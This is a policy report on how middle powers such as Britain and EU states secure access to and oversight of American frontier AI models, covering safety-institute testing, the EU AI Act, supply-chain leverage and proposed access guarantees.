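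Other countries also benefited, because the AI Security Institute informs allied governments about new capabilities and risks. A small ally that could never have persuaded OpenAI to hand over an unreleased model could still learn from Britain's results.

In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the Institute's name and said the Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had earlier invited grant applications on such social questions. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets both the change and Britain's decision to join the United States in refusing to sign that month's Paris declaration on AI as alignment with the Trump administration's priorities. If the change was partly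 meant to protect cooperation with Washington, it did so for about eighteen months.

### The request to withhold models from Britain

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the Institute before a release, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). METR, an American non-profit tester, did get access for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning, but it was studying the model's ability to do AI research, not its hacking skills (METR, 2026). That same week the Institute tested another American model, OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rates as having a "critical" level of cyber capability.

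On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

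It is unclear whether this request is why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents it as the reason, but Anthropic had withheld the model more than three weeks before Politico's report. Officials may have made the request well before it became public. Anthropic may also have acted on an earlier understanding, since it said at the model's release that it was coordinating with the government on wider access. The Astra test fits the stated policy only if American officials had already reviewed Astra.

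The effect on later models is also unclear. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counted the Claude Opus 5.5 launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither company had confirmed it.

The American position has a reasonable security argument behind it. Every extra organisation that holds an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it, and a government will want to repair its own networks first. But putting the United States first could leave Britain with no time to prepare before release. If American officials take 30 days, the maximum under the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, and the developer releases the model on day 31, British testers get it no earlier than ordinary customers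 unless the developer delays the launch for them. If the Institute could start on day 15, Britain would have two weeks to prepare and the United States would still have a two-week head start.

The Institute could have tested Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, but its stricter safeguards in cybersecurity and biology would have hidden much of what the Institute wanted to measure.

### What the October reversal secured

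On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Butcher said that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes, and that the decision restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment.

After the reversal, American developers could give Britain early access "without running afoul of" the administration, as Reuters put it in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but they had no duty to do so. A developer can still keep a model back, offer two days of testing instead of ten, or supply only the version with full safeguards. Washington can also make the same request again, just as informally. Conner noted that it was still unclear whether the unpublished American framework restricted such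 sharing.

The news reports mentioned only Britain, so Canada and Japan, which have their own testing institutes, could not tell from the reversal whether American companies were free to share models with them. Britain also had more to offer than most countries. Bloomberg describes its Institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so American developers lose useful work when they can't send it their models. This may have helped Narayan, although there is no public evidence of why the administration changed its mind.

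On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The US government will presumably be entitled to those reports, while Britain still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

### Who learned first about the cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies said in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

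The US government then briefed the British government. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Governments without a private briefing had to wait for the public warning of 2 December, when the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to *post-quantum* cryptography. These newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The companies did not explain their own part until 5 December, and they did not name any algorithms.

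The public warning was useful even without the details, because any ministry could start moving its systems to the new standards. But a government that did not know which algorithms were weak could not tell which systems to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI had known about the problem for longer than most governments, and they moved their target for finishing their own migration up by several years, to the first half of 2027.

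Withholding the methods protects everyone who has not yet upgraded. It also gives an advantage to governments that know more than the public, because their intelligence agencies could in principle exploit a weakness before other countries repair it. There is no public evidence that any agency has done so.

A recipient country's government would have gained more here from a rule requiring developers to warn it of dangers they find than from a right to test models. The companies' own researchers made the discoveries. An outside tester would have needed the same unreleased models and a reason to examine the same mathematics, so a right to test might not have helped.

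### Attaching duties to a model built abroad

A government can set conditions for selling a product in its own territory, as governments do for cars and medicines, even though it cannot send inspectors to a data centre in California. The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including by selling access over the internet, wherever the company is based. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

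Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to the EU's AI Office on request
- tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the material it used for training

Open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry what the Act calls *systemic risk*. The Act presumes a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the Act's threshold. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and evaluate it, including by simulating attacks.

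Suppose an American company sells such a model to a Spanish hospital network. If the company follows the EU's voluntary code of practice, it sends the AI Office a safety report around the time of release. If the model later seriously disrupts the hospitals, the company has to report this within days. The hospitals have separate duties if they use AI for purposes that the Act classes as high-risk. Spain's authorities can therefore hold the hospitals responsible within the country, and the AI Office can take up problems with the developer.

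Most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the code when it came out in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on sale in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

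The Act would have given the EU only limited help with the problems of autumn 2026. It requires developers to report on their models but does not guarantee officials time to test them before release. The duties that come with selling in the EU do not apply to a model sold only in the United States, although selling Fable 5.1 in Europe would probably bring its underlying model within the Act's reach. The duty to report serious incidents would not have covered the cryptographic discoveries, because it applies only when an AI system has caused harm. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of EU and Californian rules in which Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses.

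### What twenty jurisdictions require

Few other recipients have gone as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, regulators' guidance, national strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and territories, plus the EU, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They read the original texts and had an outside expert check the findings for each jurisdiction. Where a full search found no relevant provision, they said so, so that readers could tell a missing rule from incomplete research.

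They sorted each provision into four areas, which follow a model from development to the aftermath of an accident:

1. assessing risks to a whole sector or society
2. evaluating models, or verifying what developers claim about them
3. prohibiting dangerous capabilities, uses or outcomes, and detecting breaches
4. reporting serious incidents

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules or guidance in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had them in all four. Only five had more than one provision in every area. Binding law contained 22 per cent of the provisions. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most of the definitions were in strategies and guidance, which nobody can enforce.

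Duties fall mainly on local users of AI, partly because four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. A financial regulator, for example, can tell banks to report failures of the AI they use, but has no authority over the company that trained the model. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found.

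Prohibitions followed the same pattern, with bans on what people do with AI nearly four times as common as bans on what a system can do. Officials can enforce a ban on using AI to make sexual images of children, for example, only after someone breaks it. A ban on selling any model that can produce such images would require tests before release.

In October 2026, Narayan was preparing amendments to a British cybersecurity bill that would make operators of critical national infrastructure report AI-related breaches, according to Butcher. The government would learn more about attacks on power stations and water companies, but not about unreleased models.

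The counts need some care because they list France and Germany separately from the EU, whose law binds them, so they cover fewer than twenty independent legal systems. A vague sentence and a detailed duty each count as one provision. The mapping also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have confidential arrangements with developers or with the US government.

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fill many of these gaps themselves before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to ban. A government could, for instance, let its testing institute order public bodies to stop using a model that failed a test. The developer could still release the model, but it would have a commercial reason to fix it.

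### Whether foreign developers will comply

A developer will follow a country's rules if leaving the market would cost it more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes a profit of €4 billion a year in the EU, where compliance costs €100 million. With worldwide turnover of €50 billion, it could be fined up to €1.5 billion for breaking the rules, so it does best to comply. If a small country where it earns €5 million set separate rules that cost €20 million to follow, the company would leave. It would stay if that country accepted the documents it had already prepared for the EU, at an extra cost of €1 million. Small countries therefore have good reason to copy the EU's requirements instead of designing their own.

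Scarce chips weaken even the EU's position, as they do in bargaining over access. If leaving cost the company only €200 million, because it could sell the computing time elsewhere, a modest rise in compliance costs could be enough to make it leave.

Companies have withheld products before. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after an order from the data-protection authority, and restored it about four weeks later with age checks and clearer privacy information. In 2024 Meta withheld its open-weight models that handle images from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Meta had less to lose, because it gave those models away. Both disputes were largely about personal data, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers will respond to the AI Act.

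Whether EU rules will change how developers behave elsewhere is also disputed. When the EU tightened its data-protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems and used the new versions worldwide. Christoph, whose work Schwab and colleagues review, doubts that this will happen with AI, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, which is expensive to customise for each market. Both may be right, since a Kenyan hospital could get a safer model because of European rules even if Kenya's government never sees the safety report.

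The United States can also pressure governments directly. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told EU ministers in Brussels to change their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. A few days earlier, the Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. European companies, including ASML and Mistral, had asked in July for a delay, so American pressure was at most one of the causes.

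Leicht thinks that enforcement of the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile and that recipient countries should focus on regulating how organisations use AI. Washington has less reason to object to rules for a country's own hospitals and banks, and local regulators can enforce them. But such rules leave a government dependent on the developer to learn what a model can do, a problem that testing and reporting duties are meant to solve.

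### Seats in international forums

Recipient countries that cannot impose such duties alone can seek common rules through international bodies. Several of these bodies give them a seat, but none of those listed below can order a developer to do anything.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, who do not represent governments | Yearly assessments that do not prescribe policy |
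| UN global dialogue on AI governance | All UN members | Discussions and a summary by the co-chairs |
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | Governments, companies and other groups | A non-binding declaration and voluntary commitments |
| G7 | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, plus the EU | Joint statements and voluntary codes |

The **UN** bodies are open to the widest range of countries. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to civilian AI. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can help a country like Peru that has no testing institute, but cannot compel a company to share an unreleased model or internal results. Schwab and colleagues review work by Chatham House researchers, who argue that meaningful global coordination is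 impossible while private companies hold the data on what models can do.

As host of the New Delhi summit, India had a large say in the agenda. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, but it was easy to sign because it did not oblige them to do anything.

The **G7** is smaller and has produced more specific rules. Through its Hiroshima Process, it drew up a voluntary code in 2023 for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Schwab and colleagues call it the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by what systems can do. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they cover belong to a wider group of countries that support the process, but most had no part in writing the code.

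The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, unlike what the other forums have produced. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, but none was from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Middle powers could also write treaties among themselves.

The United States and China have dealt with some AI questions directly with each other. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Every country has an interest in that commitment, although no other government helped to write it. The two leaders did not set up a way to verify it, and it gave other countries no rights to models or to warnings about them.

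Britain will have another opportunity in 2027, when it chairs the G20. Both producer states are members, as are recipients such as Brazil, India and South Africa. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use the presidency to seek common safety standards. The G20 works by consensus, so he will need the agreement of President Trump, who has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

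## What middle powers can bargain with, and what guarantees they can obtain

International bodies give recipient countries little power over AI developers, so several writers advise these countries to bargain with what they make or own. An asset gives a country leverage over a producer state if the producer needs it, cannot soon replace it, and believes the country would accept the losses from withholding it. Suppose only one country makes the chemical needed to clean a certain kind of chip. If chipmakers hold a month's stock and need two years to build another plant, an embargo could hurt them badly. But they will ignore the threat if they expect the government to give in within two weeks to save its own exporters.

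The government must also control the asset, which is often harder than it looks because having a headquarters or a factory in the country is not enough. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Swiss companies are linked to nine of them, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with four on its territory and one linked to its own firms. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from the Chinese plants that packaged most of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers warned of stoppages, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

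### Six assets compared

The replacement times in this table are rough estimates, because nobody has had to replace any of these suppliers in full.

| Asset | Share of supply | Time to replace | What the holder depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | All extreme-ultraviolet machines | Probably a decade from a standing start | American light sources, German optics, NATO |
| Taiwanese chip fabrication | 92% of leading-edge logic chips | Four to five years for one factory, much longer for the whole industry | American tools, design software, customers and military support |
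| South Korean memory | About four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips in 2025 | Two to four years for a new plant | American tools and troops, US permission to equip plants in China |
| Japanese materials | About nine-tenths of advanced photoresist | One to several years, depending on the chemical | Foreign chipmakers' orders, American military support |
| Gulf capital and energy | No dominant share | Months for money, years for power | American chips and export licences |
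| European industrial data | No reliable figure | Varies by industry | American cloud services and models |

**Dutch lithography machines** come closest to a true monopoly. ASML delivered its first extreme-ultraviolet prototypes to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but no working chips. The Dutch government would still find it hard to use this monopoly against Washington. ASML makes the light sources in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013, so the United States could stop production of the machines. An embargo on American customers would also not affect Nvidia, the main target, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The Dutch would have to stop supplying Taiwan, and the machines already there would keep running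 until they needed parts or service.

**Taiwan** could do more damage, and sooner, because Nvidia has no other source for most of its chips. TSMC took more than four years to get from announcing its first advanced factory in Arizona, in May 2020, to volume production there at the end of 2024, and the factory started with technology older than TSMC's best in Taiwan. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, so few people in Washington would believe a threat to withhold chips. Its leverage is also shrinking, because each factory that Taiwanese companies build in the United States makes Taiwan easier to replace. In a trade agreement of January 2026, those companies pledged to invest $250 billion there, much of it in chips.

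**South Korea's** memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, compete with an American supplier, Micron, which could expand if they stopped selling, though not quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a material shortage of memory for AI. The Korean companies therefore have considerable power over prices this year, but less over American policy in five years. They also need Washington's permission to bring American tools into their factories in China.

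Japan has already tried to use its position in materials as leverage against South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths in two years, but its chipmakers found it much harder to replace the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. Japan kept more leverage over the materials that were harder to make, but it permanently lost customers and did not get a settlement of the dispute at the time.

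**Gulf capital** is easier to replace than any of these. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. By comparison, private investors put $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 alone, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. Energy is a better asset. A large data centre can wait years for a grid connection, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which Americans' opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months. But Norway and Canada can offer power too, and a Gulf data centre is of little use without American chips.

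**European industrial data** is the hardest asset to assess. Brookings considers physical and industrial AI the most realistic opportunity for middle powers, because they have factories, robots and records of how both perform. China is already strong here, so Brookings advises middle powers to focus on uses where security, reliability and legal control matter more than cost. But the data belongs to thousands of companies. The German government cannot easily withhold a car-parts maker's production records, and an American developer can sign contracts with the companies one at a time.

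None of these assets gives its holder a strong position on all three conditions. The countries that could make the most damaging threats depend on the United States for their defence, so those threats are the least believable. Most of these countries have also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. According to BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’*, its members by January 2026 included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the UAE, while Taiwan attended some discussions as a guest. The EU signed on 23 June, when Washington was still blocking European access to Anthropic's two best models. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* calls joining the right move, but there is no public evidence that the EU got an access guarantee in return.

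A country can at least keep the assets it has. Chatham House advises governments to look for existing strengths in their supply chains, invest in one or two of them, and take powers to block foreign takeovers. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of the London company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

### Leicht's bottleneck strategy

In February 2025, Leicht argued that middle powers should stop trying to build frontier models and look for bottlenecks, things that become scarce as intelligence becomes cheap. For example, an AI system might design a thousand new medicines in a week, but someone still has to test and manufacture them. He suggested four kinds of bottleneck: parts of the chip supply chain (the Netherlands and Taiwan), unusual sources of data (Israel and Singapore), robotics (South Korea and Japan), and general industrial capacity (Germany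 and Japan).

His strategic argument is that AI multiplies what a country can already do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 180 units of industrial capacity and the United States has 100. American AI would have to be 1.8 times as effective as Chinese AI for the United States to match China. If allies with another 60 units adopted American AI, it would have to be only 1.125 times as effective. Washington would therefore have a reason to give those allies models, chips and protection.

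Leicht's plan starts with buying enough computing power to run crucial models at home. The government then picks a sector outside AI that limits how much AI can achieve in the physical world and matters in the US-China rivalry. It automates that sector, frees its data for use, and trades access to the sector for access to AI. He advises negotiating early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. He also thinks the plan is easier to sell to voters than a national AI project, since it helps industries they already know and would leave the country better off even if AI disappointed.

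Leicht's argument is weak against the worry that AI will also strengthen American industry and make allied factories unnecessary. He replies that comparative advantage has survived earlier technological changes, but comparative advantage only means that both sides gain something from trade. The United States might gain a little from buying German machine tools and still manage comfortably without them, which would leave Germany with very little leverage despite its exports.

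Leicht later shifted his focus from single bottlenecks towards integrating whole industries. His *Forging a Pax Silica* (December 2025) argued that shared values and strategic logic had failed to keep alliances stable, and that allies should rely on "hard leverage and mutual dependency". He told 80,000 Hours that the goal should be supply chains integrated across the alliance, with the United States and the middle powers each doing what they are good at.

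Leicht's essay *Alliance Engine* applies this to European manufacturing. As Caffarra summarises it, governments would encourage joint ventures between American developers and European manufacturers, subsidise them and relax the rules on industrial data. Leicht now accepts that hosting foreign data centres is not a geopolitical strategy by itself. He expects European companies to keep a fair share of the profits because neither side could take over the other's contribution.

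A German machine-tool maker, for instance, might let an American developer adapt a model to ten years of sensor records. The model would run in a German data centre and predict breakdowns, and the developer would take a share of the savings. If Washington ordered a cut-off, the developer would lose that income and American factories might lose a supplier.

### Caffarra's objection

Caffarra replied in October 2026 that this would repeat Europe's mistake with American digital platforms, this time in its factories. A month later, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), she wrote that the plan assumes the two sides are simply trading their specialities, that leverage will bring Europe a fair share of the profits, and that a contract can hold both sides to the terms. She rejects all three assumptions. She argues that profits go to the side with better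 outside options, and that a factory has no such options once it runs on one company's model.

Her best example is the app store. Apple and Google need apps in general but hardly ever need a particular one, because there are two stores and about two million apps. Their need for apps therefore gives individual app developers little of the protection they once expected. American AI developers might likewise need European industry as a whole but be willing to lose any single manufacturer. The mutual dependence Leicht describes would then exist between the continents but not between the individual companies negotiating prices.

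Caffarra is also worried about what the supplier would learn. To be useful, a model would have to read a company's designs, customer contracts, prices, margins and correspondence. She asks why anyone should trust that this data would stay in Germany. A supplier that knew a customer's margins would also know how much it could charge that customer.

She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and make more use of open-weight models. She helped found EuroStack, which campaigns for this and has attacked the "middle power" label as a form of resignation. Some European AI companies also oppose relying on imports. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arthur Mensch of Mistral warned Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on the frontier, and that the head of the translation company DeepL said it needed its own models.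 Both companies would gain from the policy she favors, just as American developers would gain from Leicht's.

The dispute depends largely on how hard it is for a manufacturer to change models after integration. If the machine-tool maker keeps its own records, owns the software that connects them to the model, and tests a substitute every year, it might be able to switch in a few weeks and avoid Caffarra's trap, at some expense. If the supplier's tools have spread through every department and nobody remembers how the old system worked, switching could take years, and Caffarra would be right. Neither of them offers measurements. A government could get some by paying a few manufacturers to replace their models and recording the time, cost and lost output.

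### Davidson's threat to turn to China

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of very advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, thinks middle powers should ask for much more. He expects American companies to develop *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, and the United States to dominate the world economy as a result. He wants Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to demand the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

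Davidson thinks access alone might keep these countries prosperous. Makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value their products create, and most of the factories, workers and expertise that AI needs to be productive are outside the United States. But he sees only one way middle powers could make Washington listen, which is to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses them access. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians now discuss.

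The threat meets the first two conditions for leverage, because the United States needs the equipment and could not replace ASML or TSMC for years. It fails the third for most of the countries on his list. Taiwan can't turn to China for help, because China claims its territory. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces partly because of China and its ally North Korea. European states are less exposed to China, but IP Quarterly describes them as unable to defend themselves properly against Russia, which makes a break with Washington very dangerous. American export law would also let Washington retaliate by cutting off parts and software that the allies' factories need.

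China might not be a dependable supplier either. Its companies publish strong open-weight models today, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the Chinese government could restrict future ones. A country that had broken with the United States to get Chinese AI would then have almost nothing left to bargain with.

A smaller threat may win larger concessions if it is more believable. Suppose the United States would lose 1,000 units if a middle power turned to China, but American officials think there is only a 1 per cent chance of that happening. The expected loss is 10 units, so they would concede no more than that to avoid it. If the United States would lose 50 units from a refusal to tighten the next round of export controls, and officials think the chance of refusal is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 30 units. The Netherlands could plausibly make a threat of this kind about servicing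 ASML's older machines in China, unless Congress passes the measure that would press the Dutch to copy American limits.

Davidson also suggests buying shares in AI companies in return for access guarantees. Shareholders do not usually get such guarantees. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies on average and has no special claim on their products. An early investor in a company short of money could ask for more, but the US government could still override the agreement.

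Davidson has a more radical plan for later, in which allies would demand the means to disable American data centres if Washington broke its promises, and would insist that superintelligence be designed to refuse any order to attack or overpower them. He acknowledges that the second demand would be difficult to make binding, because the United States would have to give up the ability to retrain or replace the system, and other countries would have to verify that it had done so. He advises allies to start with smaller requests, such as publication of the rules that govern AI models used by the US government.

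### Alignment with one supplier

Countries with little to threaten others with can offer loyalty instead. Under the strategy Chatham House calls "align", a state commits itself to the American or Chinese system in exchange for guaranteed access, better treatment and lower costs. This suits countries that face serious security threats, have limited technical ability or already have a close alliance, though the UAE chose it from a strong position.

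An aligned country may later have to adopt its supplier's standards and do without the rival side's technology, and it is exposed if the supplier's priorities change. Chatham House therefore recommends "informed dependence". The government would write down each party's obligations and when either may suspend the agreement. It would also keep enough experts to judge foreign systems and to be able to leave if the terms deteriorated. The country has to ask for such terms when it aligns, because it has less to offer afterwards.

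The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes an approach of this kind for Australia. Australia's AI industry is small, but the country has other things to offer. It hosts the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, mines more lithium than any other country, signed a critical minerals agreement with Washington in October 2025, and has land and sunlight for data centres. But it already gives the United States most of this without any conditions about AI, and withdrawing it would be slow and costly. Australia would probably do better to make new projects, such as a minerals refinery, conditional on AI access than to threaten existing ones.

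Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, supports a strategy based on imports. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a separate essay that month, Leicht extended his argument about rivals with better models to government, since AI-written appeals could overwhelm a tax office with weaker tools. He sees national champions as a small part of the answer at most, because governments tend to protect them by making everyone else use worse products.

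Fast adoption could bring a country large gains regardless of its bargaining position. Davidson thinks it would also improve that position, since developers would lose more money by cutting off a heavy user, but this is only partly true because the country would lose more too. Suppose a country pays a developer 20 units a year for a service worth 100. If the service stops, the developer loses at most 20, while the country loses 80 after saving the fee, plus the cost of switching. If use doubles, both losses double and the gap between them widens. The developer has more reason to lobby for that customer in Washington, but such commercial interests did not prevent the June cut-off. A country that adopts quickly therefore needs a guarantee more than one that holds back.

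### What a guarantee would contain

Leicht distinguishes three risks that an import agreement should cover. A supplier may raise its prices or lower its quality once a customer is committed. It may ration supply when computing power is short, as oil exporters do, or its government may cut the customer off altogether, as Russia did with gas. Competition between suppliers deals with the first risk. Guarding against the other two requires promises about capacity and about what the supplier's government will do.

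Woodward and Rogoyski recommend modelling such promises on those that governments already exchange about energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, remedies, and a right to buy a fallback. In plain words, an agreement might read:

1. **Notice.** The US government and the developer will give 90 days' notice, with written reasons, before restricting a model. In an emergency they may act at once, but must explain the restriction within seven days and review it every fortnight.
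2. **Continuity.** Hospitals, power companies and other services on an agreed list will keep the model, or another that has passed the same tests, for twelve months after any restriction.
3. **Local copy.** The developer will install the weights of a named model in a secure data centre in the country and replace them with a newer version every six months. If the online service stops, the listed services may go on using the copy.
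4. **Equal treatment.** Customers will get new models on the same day as American customers. Approved cyber defenders will get restricted models no more than 14 days after American ones.
5. **Dispute settlement.** An independent panel will rule on any complaint within 30 days and may order compensation.

In return, the country would guard the weights, record who used them and deny access to an agreed list of hostile organisations. These duties would be expensive because the developer would be handing over a product that cost billions to create, and a single theft would be enough to lose it.

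Both the developer and the US government would have to sign the agreement, because a developer can promise notice only of its own decisions, and ordinary technology contracts excuse a company that stops a service because the law requires it to. The local copy of the model would also need an export licence that lasted as long as the agreement.

If these terms had been in force during the June 2026 cut-off, the emergency exception would still have let Washington switch off Fable 5 the same evening. Anthropic's older models stayed online, so the continuity clause might have added little. But foreign governments would have learned the reasons for the cut-off within a week, and the equal-treatment clause would have given French power companies access to Mythos 5 soon after American ones. The local copy would have mattered far more if the order had covered every Anthropic model.

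### Existing agreements that contain some of these terms

No published agreement between governments contains all five terms for frontier AI. The closest examples cover one or two of these terms, or apply to another product.

| Agreement | Useful term | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | Cooperation on AI and computing | Binding duties; Washington suspended it within three months |
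| Gulf chip agreements | Planned volumes | A public text; protection if licences stop |
| Microsoft's European commitments, 2025 | A contractual duty to contest shutdown orders; backup code in Switzerland | Any promise by the US government |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | Gemini models on the customer's own premises | A right to new versions if the law forbids them |
| US defence supply arrangements | Priority delivery in a crisis | Legal force; coverage of AI services |

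The wording of the British deal made cooperation depend on progress in wider trade talks, which gave Washington an easy way to suspend it. Leicht regrets the suspension because he considers the deal close to what middle powers need. He thinks most of the developers' own agreements with countries, such as OpenAI's Stargate projects, are too small to guarantee AI for a whole economy.

Microsoft's April 2025 promise goes further than most. Microsoft committed in its contracts with European governments to fight any order to suspend its cloud services there, in court if necessary. It also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them. These terms offer real protection for continuity of service, but they cover only cloud software. Microsoft would still have to obey the order if it lost, and it could not promise access to a model that belonged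 to another company.

Google already provides a version of the local copy. Customers such as NATO and several Singaporean agencies have bought systems that can run without a connection to the internet or to Google, and Google offers its Gemini models on them. Developers can therefore host closed models on a customer's premises without losing control of the models' weights, at least for customers they trust.

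The American defence arrangements could be a template for allocating scarce computing power. More than fifteen countries have agreed with the Pentagon that each side may ask for priority when it urgently needs the other's military goods. The arrangements are not binding, but officials know whom to call and have a procedure to follow. An equivalent for AI could give the defenders of a foreign power grid priority over ordinary American customers during an attack.

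Dispute settlement is the hardest term to make effective. Trade treaties generally let governments break their promises for reasons of national security, and the United States maintains that only it can judge whether its reasons qualify. Commercial arbitration is more useful, though it awards money rather than restoring supply. After Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, a tribunal awarded the German company Uniper more than €13 billion, which Uniper had little prospect of collecting. Austria's OMV won €230 million and recovered it by withholding payments for gas it was still receiving, but Russia's Gazprom then stopped delivering. These cases suggest that Caffarra goes too far in saying long contracts are almost never enforceable, and that a country should hold something the supplier wants, such as an unpaid bill, before a dispute begins.

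### Why Europe built Galileo

Europe has relied on an American technology before, and it built its own despite American assurances. For years the US military deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate, so a user's position could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe went on to fund Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

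Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friendly states build their own version of a vital service that another state controls, because that state's assurances are never fully credible. They expect the problem to be worse with AI, since private companies own the models and owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. Distrust was only one of Europe's reasons for building Galileo, its satellite navigation system. Europe also wanted contracts for its space industry, better accuracy and civilian control, and might well have built the system even if it had trusted Washington completely.

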